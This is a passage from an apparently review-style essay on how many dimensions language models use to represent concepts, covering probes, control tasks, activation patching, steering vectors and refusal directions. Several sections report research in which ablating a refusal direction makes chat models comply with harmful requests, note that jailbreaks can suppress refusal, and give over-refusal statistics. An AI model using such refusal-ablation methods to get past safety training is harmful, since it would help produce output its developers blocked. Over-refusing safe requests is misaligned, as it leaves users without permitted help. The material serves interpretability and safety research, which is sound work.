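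Pedashenko and colleagues also measured 189 texts that each came in an elementary, an intermediate and an advanced version. The elementary versions averaged 9.5 dimensions and the advanced ones 12.5. They still regard genre as the stronger factor, because even the elementary versions scored higher than scientific writing. But rewriting the same texts moved the average by three dimensions, as much as the whole range between their genre groups.

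The team used a sparse autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B to find which kinds of content were associated with dimension. Features related to formal, academic writing correlated with lower dimension, and features related to personal or emotional writing with higher dimension. The listed correlations for the academic features are around −0.3 to −0.36, so each accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in dimension between texts.

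### Adding more subjects

If the 50-attribute model is a good guide, the dimension should rise as a stimulus set covers more subjects. In *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this with general-knowledge questions from a standard benchmark, which they divided into 13 types. They estimated the dimension of the models' activations on one type of question, then added the other types one at a time, re-estimating it each time. The dimension rose as the questions became more diverse.

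The dimension rose more slowly in some models than in others. Ma and colleagues link slower growth to a higher intrinsic dimension in the model's vocabulary table, which holds the vectors the model looks up before it processes any context. Their explanation is that these models have more room to represent different concepts and so don't need extra dimensions during reasoning.

The design does not isolate the effect of variety, though, because each new type of question also increased the amount of data. It is also unclear what the growth in dimension consists of. According to the paper's methods, the dimension is estimated separately for each question, from the sequence of activations while the model writes its answer, and then combined across questions. An average of these estimates would rise only if the later types of question had higher dimensions themselves, and it would not measure the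 extra directions that separate one subject from another. A better test would pool the activations from all the questions, keep the total number fixed, and add the types in several orders.

### Estimates that stay the same

Some estimates barely change as researchers add data. The clearest example comes from work on *in-context learning*, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B on 34 relations, such as the one between countries and their capitals. Each prompt contained 12 examples of a relation, followed by a new item to complete. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token in a late layer.

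They looked for the directions in which the activations varied together with the correct answers, rather than measuring the dimension of the whole cloud of activations. They computed the covariance between each activation coordinate and each coordinate of the answer's output vector, and kept the smallest number of directions that accounted for 98% of the total squared covariance. This gave a subspace of about 70 dimensions, out of 4,096.

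The number was stable in two tests. It fell from 69 to 61 as the researchers used more examples to estimate the subspace, then stayed at 61 or 62. It stayed between 68 and 74, with no trend, as they increased the number of examples in the prompt from 2 to 12. They conclude that further examples in the prompt give the model more evidence about the same relation without creating new task directions.

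Interventions support the claim that the subspace matters. The researchers ran the model on prompts with corrupted examples and replaced the part of the activation inside a 73-dimensional version of the subspace with the corresponding part from an intact prompt. Accuracy rose from 40.0% to 60.5%, compared with 66.0% for intact prompts. Replacing the other 4,023 dimensions instead did not improve accuracy.

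But both stability tests changed only the amount of data, and kept the same 34 relations, model and layer throughout. In the 50-attribute model, a researcher who kept adding texts that varied in the same three attributes would also get a stable answer of three. This kind of stability shows that the sample is large enough, but it can't show whether a different kind of text would need different directions.

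Other experiments in the paper did change the task. In one, the examples paired English words with French or Spanish translations, and the model had to work out which language to use. With the same model, layer and 98% rule, the subspace had 92 dimensions, well above the range of 61 to 74, even though the prompts called for only two rules instead of 34.

The likely reason is that the method counts variety in the answers as well as in the rules. If the answer's output vector depended only on the relation, 34 relations could produce at most 34 directions. A count above 60 must therefore include differences between answers to the same kind of question. Translations of ordinary words probably vary more than answers to the factual questions, which would raise the count for the translation task.

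The directions depended on the task too. Tang and colleagues tried to switch the model from one relation to another by replacing only the part of its activation inside a subspace. This worked 58.8% of the time with the subspace for the right set of tasks, but only 3.3% of the time with a subspace of the same size estimated from an unrelated task. That is close to the rates for a random subspace (2.3%) and for no intervention (2.5%). Prompts that lacked the relevant task would therefore have produced a subspace of about the right size but with the wrong directions.

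Activations inside the subspace did stay similar when the researchers changed only the style of the prompt, writing the same examples as symbols, as questions and answers, and as ordinary prose. The three versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 inside the subspace, compared with 0.89 for the full activations. This is evidence that the directions reflect the task and not its wording, at least for these three styles.

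A dimension count would be stronger evidence about the model if it stopped rising as researchers added new kinds of text while keeping the number of texts, their length and their final words fixed. In the 50-attribute model, the count would climb to 50 and level off. The plateau would also have to lie well below the limit of n − 1 and within the range where the estimator is reliable, because the limit or an unreliable estimator could produce a plateau by itself. Contrast sets for traits such as refusal or deception instead vary one property and hold as much else as possible constant, so a low count on such a set is partly a result of its design.

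## Does one working direction show a one-dimensional representation?

Finding one direction that works does not show that a model represents refusal in one dimension. The standard methods take a contrast set of two groups of prompts and return a single direction, however the model represents refusal. Researchers often conclude that a trait is one-dimensional when that direction separates the groups or changes the behaviour, but many other directions might also work.

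### The labels cap the count

The mean difference between two groups is always a single vector. If a model spread a trait evenly over fifty perpendicular directions, the mean difference would be the sum of fifty small differences, which is still one vector.

With k groups, the averages span at most k − 1 dimensions, because two points fit on a line, three on a plane, and so on. Seven weekdays can span at most six dimensions, and Haiku's 150 character counts at most 149. The weekday circle uses two dimensions and the character counts about six, both well below the cap, so these results reflect the models and not just the number of groups. With two groups the cap is one, so finding a single dimension doesn't show that the model's representation is one-dimensional.

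Linear probes have the same limit. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property uses only the activation's position along one direction, so any such property that a linear probe can read has a readout dimension of one.

The number of directions a probe needs can be informative when there are more than two labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) reports results for linear probes that identify 45 parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe needs at most 44 directions for 45 labels, but one restricted to ten was right 97.0% of the time, compared with 97.2% for an unrestricted probe.

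### Any labelling of a few hundred prompts is separable

A linear probe in d dimensions has d weights and a threshold. Choosing them to give n points particular scores means solving n linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. A solution exists for every choice of scores if n is at most d + 1 and no point lies in the flat space through the others. In a plane, for example, a line can split the corners of a triangle in any way, but no line separates two opposite corners of a square from the other two.

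A linear probe can perfectly separate 400 prompts in 4,096 dimensions even if we label them at random, so perfect accuracy on the training prompts is not evidence that the model represents the labelled property.

Testing on held-out prompts solves this problem, because a probe can't predict coin tosses for new prompts. But a probe can still pass the test by using a shortcut that works on both the old and new prompts. Hewitt and Liang invented *control labels* to measure one such shortcut. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising individual words. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control labels.

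| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, ten directions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network did best on the real labels, but it also memorised arbitrary ones very well, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same control label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read activations from a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on how clearly the activations identify words, as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

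A control works best when it targets the shortcut that researchers suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which hidden states lead to success on a question. Success rates vary with a state's position, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

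### One direction against 1,024 dimensions

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested whether one direction can separate reasoning from factual recall in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model whose activations have 1,024 dimensions. The test used 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions with similar length distributions. At the best layer, the direction between the two groups' mean activations classified held-out examples with 99.75% accuracy and an AUROC of 1.00. A probe using all 1,024 dimensions did no better, and neither did that probe's weight vector used as a single direction. A probe trained on random labels scored 49%.

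A linear probe combines directions by adding them into one, so its weight vector alone was bound to do as well as the full probe, even if the model had encoded the distinction in several directions. This contradicts Nabi's argument that the full probe would then have done better. The mean difference could have done worse than the probe, so its success does show that the simplest way of weighting the coordinates was good enough for these two groups.

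A classifier that used only word frequencies also separated the groups, with 96% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.99. Nabi therefore claims only that one direction separates these groups, not that the model has a general direction for reasoning.

The direction was also not unique. In the middle layers, the cosine similarity between the mean difference and the probe's weights fell to about 0.73, although each separated the groups almost perfectly. In a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the mean difference had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45 with the original, yet a probe still separated the groups perfectly. A monitor built on a fixed direction might therefore need refitting after further training. However, Nabi tested each direction only on the model it came from, so the old direction may still work to some extent.

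### Two geometries behind the same probe

Even a probe that passes all these controls cannot show how much of the representation is devoted to a property. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) contrasts two possibilities. In a *linear world model*, the activations are mostly a linear copy of the quantities of interest, such as the positions of objects in a picture. In a *kernel machine*, the network expands its input into many nonlinear features, and a weighted sum of them can recover position along with a great many other quantities. If the network is wide enough, almost any smooth quantity can be recovered this way even when the weights are random. In the paper's simulation, a linear probe recovered two coordinates almost perfectly from an untrained network with about 100 units.

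They propose three tests to distinguish these geometries. *Reverse predictivity* predicts the activations from the known quantities and measures the share of variance explained. No r quantities can linearly explain more variance than the top r principal components, so the result is best read as a fraction of that maximum. *Spectral concentration* measures how close those top components are to being linear functions of the quantities. The last test trains a probe under one condition and applies it under another.

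In simulated networks with 1,024 units, the linear readout was essentially perfect in every case, but reverse predictivity ranged from about 0.2 for an untrained network to 0.78 for one trained to report the coordinates and 0.99 when that training also penalized large weights.

Real vision models fell between the two extremes. The researchers showed DINOv3, an image model, drawings of four people and two animals. A linear probe recovered the positions with an average R² of 0.88, but the positions explained only 18% of the variance in the activations, compared with 2% in an untrained copy. In one of two drawing styles, the explained variance was 35% of the ceiling for the trained model and 5% for the untrained one. Probes trained on one style partly transferred to the other, though the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65. In larger versions of DINOv3, probes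 recovered position more accurately, but position explained a smaller share of the variance.

The mathematical argument applies equally to language models, and Kutluozen and colleagues say their tests do too, once someone specifies the quantities to look for. The percentages may differ in language models. Scores for traits also need careful interpretation, because a direction that controls behaviour can score low if it holds very little variance, like coordinate C in the hypothetical three-coordinate model. A quantity that follows a curve, like Haiku's character count, would also score low. A contrast set raises the score because it removes the variation that the trait doesn't explain.

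### Removing one direction after another

Coordinate B in the same example is readable but unused. To test whether a real model uses a direction, researchers often ablate it and measure how much worse the model performs. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this test can fail because the information is still there after the ablation.

Suppose a model stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. Ablating that direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second copy. Performance collapses if later layers use the first copy and doesn't change if they use the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs y.

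Jiang found the same problem in small models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string of bits has had an odd number of ones so far. In one model, the probe was 98.7% accurate before the direction was ablated, and a new probe was 98.8% accurate afterward. On this task and one about combining permutations, ablating the direction reduced performance by less than 5%, which might suggest the models didn't use the information.

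*Iterative removal* fits a probe, removes its direction, fits a new probe to what remains, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. Jiang collected directions this way, stopping at 100 if probes could still read the property, and then deleted them all while the model was running. The models did depend on the information, since they lost 78–98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of model and task, whereas deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4%.

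In one training run, by contrast, removing 23 directions lowered a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, where chance is 50%, but the model solved the task as well as before. A probe could read the information in that layer before the removal, but the model didn't depend on it being linearly readable.

The control with random directions matters more as the removed set grows. On a task about nested brackets, Jiang had to remove 100 of 128 dimensions, and the models lost 31–64% of their accuracy when random sets of that size were removed. With only 32 directions removed, the transformer lost 83% of its accuracy, compared with 4% for 32 random directions.

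The number of removals needed depends on which direction we remove first, so it does not measure the dimension of the representation. In the three-coordinate model, the best probe direction is almost entirely B. Removing it leaves C, which still reveals a little about harm, so we need a second removal. If we remove the mean difference instead, what remains of B and C is their difference, which has the same distribution in both groups, so one removal is enough. More generally, once two groups have the same average, a linear probe fitted by least squares gives every coordinate a weight of zero.

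Jiang also compared layers in a version of Pythia-160M fine-tuned on the bracket task. The probe was most accurate at layer 11, but ablating a single direction did the most damage at layer 7. The layer where a probe is most accurate may therefore be the wrong place to intervene.

### Interventions through unused pathways

A successful intervention can also mislead. *Activation patching* copies an activation from a run on one text into a run on another, and *subspace patching* copies only the part along certain directions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how a patch can work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

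Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units, which hold (x, 0, x) for an input x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x. The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is *dormant*, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose we patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The first unit differs by 4 between the runs, and the patch splits this difference between the two units, adding 2 to each. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network would give for input 5, although the third unit, which normally carries the signal, hasn't changed.

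The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model completes with "Mary". The researchers trained a direction in the hidden units of one feed-forward block so that patching along it would make the model act as if the names had swapped places. The patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. But patching all the block's hidden units slightly increased that preference, and the reduction was only 13.5% when the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't affect the block's output. They even found effective directions after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

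Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream that passed these checks. It reduced the preference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after they removed the part that the relevant attention heads ignore. A reduction above 100% means the model favours the wrong name on average.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive, desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the observed cases to how the directions were trained and evaluated. The toy network partly supports their objection to the definition because, as Makelov and colleagues point out, rotating its hidden units can make the illusory direction the one that carries the signal. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix separate components of the model, so the distinction between illusory and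 signal-carrying directions is less arbitrary there.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a check that doesn't require identifying dormant directions. To a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the rest changes the output in the opposite direction.

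For example, suppose the activations for two texts differ by (1, 0), and the output rises equally with both coordinates. Patching the whole activation raises the output by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises it by 1.207, and patching along the perpendicular direction lowers it by 0.207. The halfway direction raises the output more than the whole activation does because it also changes the second coordinate, which is the same for both texts.

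Training that rewards larger effects favours such directions. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a trained direction at the last state before the output shifted the answer three times as much as replacing the whole input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess effect disappeared across fourteen models. Even the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 overshoots by this standard, since patching the entire residual stream at that point reduced the preference by only 123.6%.

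If a vector reliably turns a behaviour on and off, the steering dimensionality is one by definition, but other vectors may do the same. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that if small movements along v₀ don't affect the output, then v and v + v₀ steer equally well to a first approximation. Their experiments are less convincing than this argument. Adding random perpendicular vectors of length 1 made little difference to how Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B wrote, but such vectors may be too short to matter. Two sentiment vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 also had similar effects in Llama, but this could equally mean that neither had much effect.

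### Recovering more than one direction

Concepts with many values allow a test that isn't possible with two groups. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compares ten methods for finding where a model represents animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. It draws random points from the line, flat space or curve that each method finds, and partly replaces the model's activation with each point while the model answers an unrelated prompt. A good representation of animals should make the model mention a variety of animals while still writing fluently and following the prompt. The benchmark combines these criteria into a score from 0 to 2.

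In Gemma-3-1B, the mean difference, a single direction, scored 1.04, while the methods that recover a flat space around the concept's average activation scored 1.54 to 1.59. Appapogu and colleagues conclude that a single direction does not capture such concepts well. But the single directions also pass through the origin instead of the concept's average. The flat spaces scored lower when the team moved them to the origin, and their scores barely changed when the team kept them at the average and varied the number of dimensions from 1 to 16. Even random points scattered in all directions around the average scored 1.39, though this worked much less well in the other three models. Most of the advantage in Gemma-3-1B therefore came from being centered on the concept's average rather than from using more dimensions.

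The evidence for curves is mixed too. For days of the week, a curve through the averages for the seven days scored 1.93 in Gemma-3-27B, higher than any flat space, but in Llama-3.1-8B it scored 1.71 and every flat space did better. Asking for the concept in the prompt beat most of the methods in the larger models. The benchmark can show which representations are useful for steering, but not how many dimensions a concept has, because the scores hardly change between 1 and 16 dimensions.

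## Is refusal low-dimensional?

Chat models refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. Researchers can often switch these refusals on or off by changing activations along one direction, so many papers describe refusal as one-dimensional. Researchers later found other directions that have the same effect, and some kinds of refusal that the original direction barely affects.

### The refusal direction

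The single-direction claim comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). The team studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at many layers and tokens. They then used another 64 instructions to select the *refusal direction*, the candidate that controlled refusal best and changed other behaviour least.

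"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports two tests of a refusal direction on new instructions. Adding the direction to the activations on 100 harmless instructions made the models refuse them. One model, asked for three health benefits of yoga, replied that yoga could be dangerous. Ablating the direction on 100 harmful instructions made models that had refused nearly all of them refuse far fewer.

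Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, though other directions could be too.

The models also still refused some requests after ablation. Llama-2 7B's default system prompt, the text placed before the user's request, contains explicit safety guidelines. The ablated model complied with 79.9% of the harmful requests in a standard benchmark when this prompt was absent, but with only 22.6% when it was present. Qwen 7B, whose default prompt is minimal, complied with 74.8% without its prompt and 79.2% with it. Further tests suggested that the content of the prompts did not fully explain the difference between the models.

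### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They looked for directions that make a model refuse harmless requests when added and answer harmful ones when ablated, without changing its answers to harmless requests when ablated. They then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call *concept cones*. A cone contains every combination

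λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ,

where the b's are perpendicular directions and no λ is negative. In two dimensions, this is the quarter of a plane between two perpendicular arrows. The λs can't be negative because subtracting one refusal direction could cancel the effect of adding another.

The team tested 256 random directions from each cone and found working cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they studied. The worst directions in a cone became less effective as the cone gained dimensions, especially in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped substantially beyond four dimensions.

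However, a cone can exist even if refusal depends on a single quantity. Suppose a model's activation is (a, b), which is (1, 1) for harmful requests and (0, 0) for harmless ones, and the model refuses when a + b exceeds 1.5. Ablating either coordinate lowers the sum for a harmful request from 2 to 1, so the model answers. Adding 2 to either coordinate makes it refuse a harmless request. Ablating or adding any direction between the two axes has the same effects, so the model has a two-dimensional cone even though refusal depends only on a + b.

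In this example, ablation works best along the diagonal, where it reduces the sum to zero, and worst at the edges of the cone. With five equal coordinates, ablating one would remove only a fifth of the sum. Wollschläger and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real models, where the directions at the edges of the cones tended to fail first.

The researchers also tested whether perpendicular directions act independently. Ablating one direction doesn't change the activation's component along the other in the same layer, but later layers compute their outputs from the altered activation, so that component can change there. The researchers found a refusal direction perpendicular to the mean difference and ablated each of the two separately on 128 harmful instructions. Each ablation weakened the other direction in later layers.

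They therefore propose a stricter criterion, *representational independence*. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one doesn't change the activation's cosine similarity with the other at any layer. By optimising for this property, they found several directions that barely affected each other but still influenced refusal more than random directions did. Each additional direction had a weaker effect. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together suppressed more refusals, and ablating four had a larger effect than ablating the mean-difference direction.

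The experiments by Wollschläger and colleagues are good evidence that signals for refusal travel along several directions. The team concludes that several independent mechanisms control refusal, but later layers might still add the signals together. The two coordinates in the example above are added together, yet they don't affect each other, and ablating both lowers the sum further than ablating one. The search may also have favoured directions that act like the mean difference, because the team used the mean difference to generate the refusals and harmful answers that served as targets. They acknowledge that using the same targets for every direction may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

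### Harmfulness and refusal

A more basic problem is that the two groups in the usual contrast set differ both in whether the request is harmful and in whether the model refuses, so the difference between their mean activations may combine harmfulness and refusal.

According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) extracted a harmfulness direction at a token of the instruction and a refusal direction at a token after it in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Interventions showed that the two directions have separable effects. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, could suppress the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

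A model's mistakes provide another way to separate harmfulness from refusal, since models answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, used such mistakes to compute several mean differences in Gemma 2 9B:

| Groups compared | Cosine similarity with the usual direction |
| --- | --- |
| Harmful and refused, against harmless and answered (the usual contrast, from new samples) | 0.92 |
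| Harmful and refused, against harmful and answered | about 0.47 |
| Harmless and refused, against harmless and answered | about 0.10 |

If the usual direction represented refusal in general, it should also distinguish refused from answered requests when both are harmless. The low similarity in the last row suggests that it mostly doesn't. But that figure is less reliable than the others because the direction for mistaken refusals varied a lot between datasets. Directions from two datasets had a cosine similarity of only 0.15, and one dataset had just 23 mistaken refusals.

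### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. Joad and colleagues compared eleven categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Seven involved safety or content policy, such as hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. The other four covered requests that are incomplete, have no determinate answer, exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a human. For each category, they computed the difference in mean activations between 32 prompts that called for refusal and 32 benign prompts.

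In Gemma, cosine similarities between the eleven directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. They averaged 0.71 among the safety categories, 0.64 among the other four and 0.42 between the two groups. Sampling noise doesn't explain these differences, because directions computed from different prompts in the same category had average similarities above 0.95.

A similarity of around 0.5 could arise without a shared refusal component, because ten of the eleven categories used the same pool of benign prompts. If the average activations for the benign prompts and for each category were all equally far apart, the benign average would form an equilateral triangle with any two category averages. The directions from the benign average to those two categories would then be 60° apart, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5. The higher similarities within each group are better evidence of shared structure.

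The team then steered the models along each direction and measured how many harmful and benign prompts they refused. These are the averages for Gemma:

| Steering strength | Safety directions: harmful prompts refused | Safety directions: benign prompts refused | Other directions: harmful prompts refused | Other directions: benign prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 95% | 24% | 93% | 22% |
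| 30 | 98% | 65% | 94% | 39% |
| 60 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 63% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 93% |

Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act as one control, with much the same trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals. The agreement at strength 100 is weak evidence, because the model refuses nearly everything and the rates have little room to differ. In the more informative middle rows, the other directions at strength 60 had almost the same effect as the safety directions at strength 30. We would expect this if refusal depended on a single direction, because steering along a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to it moves the activation only half as far along it.

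Ablation gave less uniform results. In Gemma, ablating any one category's direction suppressed at most 14% of the refusals in a pool covering all eleven categories. This could still be consistent with a single controlling direction, because ablation, unlike steering, can't compensate for a poor angle with more strength. If all of the refusal signal lay along the controlling direction, ablating a direction with cosine similarity c to it would remove only c² of the signal, or a quarter when c is 0.5.

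Directions computed from a mixture of all eleven categories did better, suppressing an average of 46% of refusals in Gemma, 38% in Llama and 35% in Qwen. (The paper's summary table gives 70–87% for the mixed direction, but its detailed results attribute those figures to directions built in other ways.)

One result is harder to reconcile with a single control for refusal. Researchers ablated a direction derived from safety prompts, then tested Gemma on prompts it had refused before the ablation. It still refused 34–45% of the prompts in the four non-safety categories, compared with at most 15% in each safety category. The remaining refusals in the non-safety categories must depend partly on something that the safety direction doesn't capture.

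The directions also affected the reasons a model gave for refusing. When steered along the direction for requests that treat it as human, Gemma cited its limitations as an AI in all 25 test refusals. With the direction for incomplete requests, it treated the request as unclear in 76% of refusals, and with the direction for crime, it cited harm or ethics in 88%. The pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where the direction for requests that treat the model as human mostly produced refusals on safety grounds. One direction may therefore be enough to control whether a model refuses, but controlling the kind of refusal takes more than one.

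### How many directions control refusal?

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) measures the steering dimensionality of refusal, which is the number of dimensions in the smallest subspace that reliably controls it. This number is t if control improves as the subspace grows to t dimensions and then levels off, both when inducing refusal by steering and when suppressing it by ablation.

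The paper studies two kinds of refusal in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. *Safety refusal* is the model's trained response to harmful requests. *General refusal* occurs outside safety contexts, for example when the model is instructed to decline every request, even harmless ones.

For each kind, they took 200 contrast pairs and subtracted one activation in each pair from the other. They extracted one, two, three or five directions from the 200 differences using each of three methods: PCA, singular value decomposition (similar to PCA, but without centring), and clustering, with each cluster's average as a direction. With a single cluster, the last method gives the mean difference.

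To test whether the directions could induce refusal, they steered the models on 50 harmless queries. To test suppression, they used 50 prompts in each of four conditions:

- harmful requests alone
- harmful requests with an instruction to refuse harmful requests
- harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything
- harmless requests with an instruction to refuse everything

They sampled three responses to each prompt and counted an intervention as successful only if the response was also coherent.

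One direction was enough to control safety refusal in both models. It induced refusal of harmless queries about as well as larger subspaces did, and it suppressed refusal of harmful requests whether or not the model was instructed to refuse them. In Qwen, all three extraction methods found a direction that worked, which again shows that the direction isn't unique.

In Llama, the clusters and the uncentred decomposition worked, but Wang and colleagues do not report effective control with PCA. A likely reason is that PCA subtracts the mean difference from every pair before computing its axes. The axes therefore capture how the pairs differ from each other, while control seems to depend on what they have in common.

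Even five directions were not enough for general refusal. In Llama, control levelled off at three directions when the researchers used clusters, but ablation failed in all four conditions. In Qwen, ablation changed how often the model refused but made many of its responses incoherent. Wang and colleagues conclude that general refusal has a much richer geometry than safety refusal.

But they built the two contrast sets in very different ways:

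| | Safety refusal | General refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive example | A harmful request | A harmless query followed by a refusal |
| Negative example | A harmless request | The same query followed by a helpful answer |
| Point where they recorded the activation | Before the response | After the response |
| Cause of refusal present in the text | Harmful content | None |

The safety contrast uses activations from just before the model responds, which might determine whether it refuses. The general contrast uses activations from after a complete refusal or answer, so its directions may reflect what the model has just written and have little to do with why it wrote it.

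The general contrast also leaves out the cause of the refusals in the test. The researchers instructed the model to refuse, but recorded activations on only the query and the response, without the instruction. They then tested whether the resulting directions could suppress refusals caused by such an instruction. For safety refusal, the harmful content that causes the refusals appears in both the contrast set and the test.

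These differences could explain much of the gap. A closer comparison would use harmless queries with and without an instruction to refuse, and record the activation just before the response. One could also build a safety contrast by comparing harmful requests followed by refusals with harmful requests followed by answers. If one direction were then enough to control instructed refusal, or five directions were not enough to control safety refusal, the gap would come mainly from how the contrast was built.

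In the same paper, the directions extracted from safety refusal worked well on harmful requests but did little to suppress general refusal. This result doesn't depend on the general contrast. The two kinds of refusal therefore don't share a single controlling direction in these models. General refusal might still have its own controlling direction, because the failure of five particular directions doesn't rule out a better one.

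### Harmfulness subconcepts

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, looked for low-dimensional structure in harmfulness. They trained a linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harmful request, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons, on the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B's attention layers. They counted the axes needed to account for 95% of the total squared singular values of the 55 probe vectors. They call this count the effective rank, but it differs from the entropy-based measure of the same name. The count was one at every layer except the second-to-last.

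Their formula uses the raw probe vectors without centring them, which can greatly lower the count. For example, suppose each of 55 vectors has a shared component of length 5 and its own component of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. Without centring, the first axis holds 96% of the total, so the count is one. Centring removes the shared component, and the count rises to 52. The result therefore shows that the probes point in nearly the same direction, but not that kinds of harm differ along only one dimension.

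The shared component may also include more than harmfulness. Each probe was trained on ten harmful prompts, with only ten harmless prompts as a baseline, so any quirk in that baseline could shift all the probes in the same direction. Their average accuracy fell from 90% on held-out prompts to 65% on other datasets. The words that activated them most strongly included "website" and "Halifax".

The information wasn't confined to the probe directions either. When the researchers removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe, average accuracy fell only from 90% to 87%.

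Ablating the shared direction barely changed how often the model responded safely to harmful requests. The rate went from 89% to 91%, whereas ablating a refusal direction should have lowered it. This fits the distinction between harmfulness and refusal, but the test isn't decisive, because the researchers intervened only on attention outputs in selected layers and the rest of the model could have compensated.

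### Over-refusal

A model *over-refuses* when it declines a safe request that resembles a harmful one, such as a request to translate a sentence about violence. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reports that over-refusal takes up more dimensions than correct refusal of harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, it took more principal components to explain 80% of the variance in activations for over-refused prompts than for correctly refused ones.

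They had only 48 over-refusals, fewer than their harmful refusals. A smaller sample tends to lower the number of components, so sample size doesn't explain the extra ones. But the number reflects every difference among the prompts, such as task, topic and wording. In the middle layers, the activations clustered mainly by task, and over-refused prompts lay close to answered prompts with the same task. The extra components may therefore have little to do with refusal.

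A second measure avoids much of this problem. For each task, Maskey and colleagues computed a direction from answered to refused prompts. They then measured how much of the resulting set of directions a single best direction could capture:

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.3% | 73.5% |

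Over-refusal varies more between tasks than harmful refusal does in all three models, but the difference is large only in Llama. The average directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma, where they are hardly distinct.

Interventions in Llama suggest that harmful refusal and over-refusal are controlled partly by the same direction. Ablating the harmful-refusal direction reduced over-refusal from 55% to 25% and harmful refusal from 65% to 20%. Steering adapted to each task eliminated over-refusal but left harmful refusal at 30%, so over-refusal can be at least partly controlled on its own.

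### Cloud, readout and control

These experiments don't show that the activations for refused requests form a low-dimensional cloud. Most of them computed mean differences or trained probes. Maskey and colleagues did measure such clouds, but the number of dimensions they found depends on the tasks and prompts they used.

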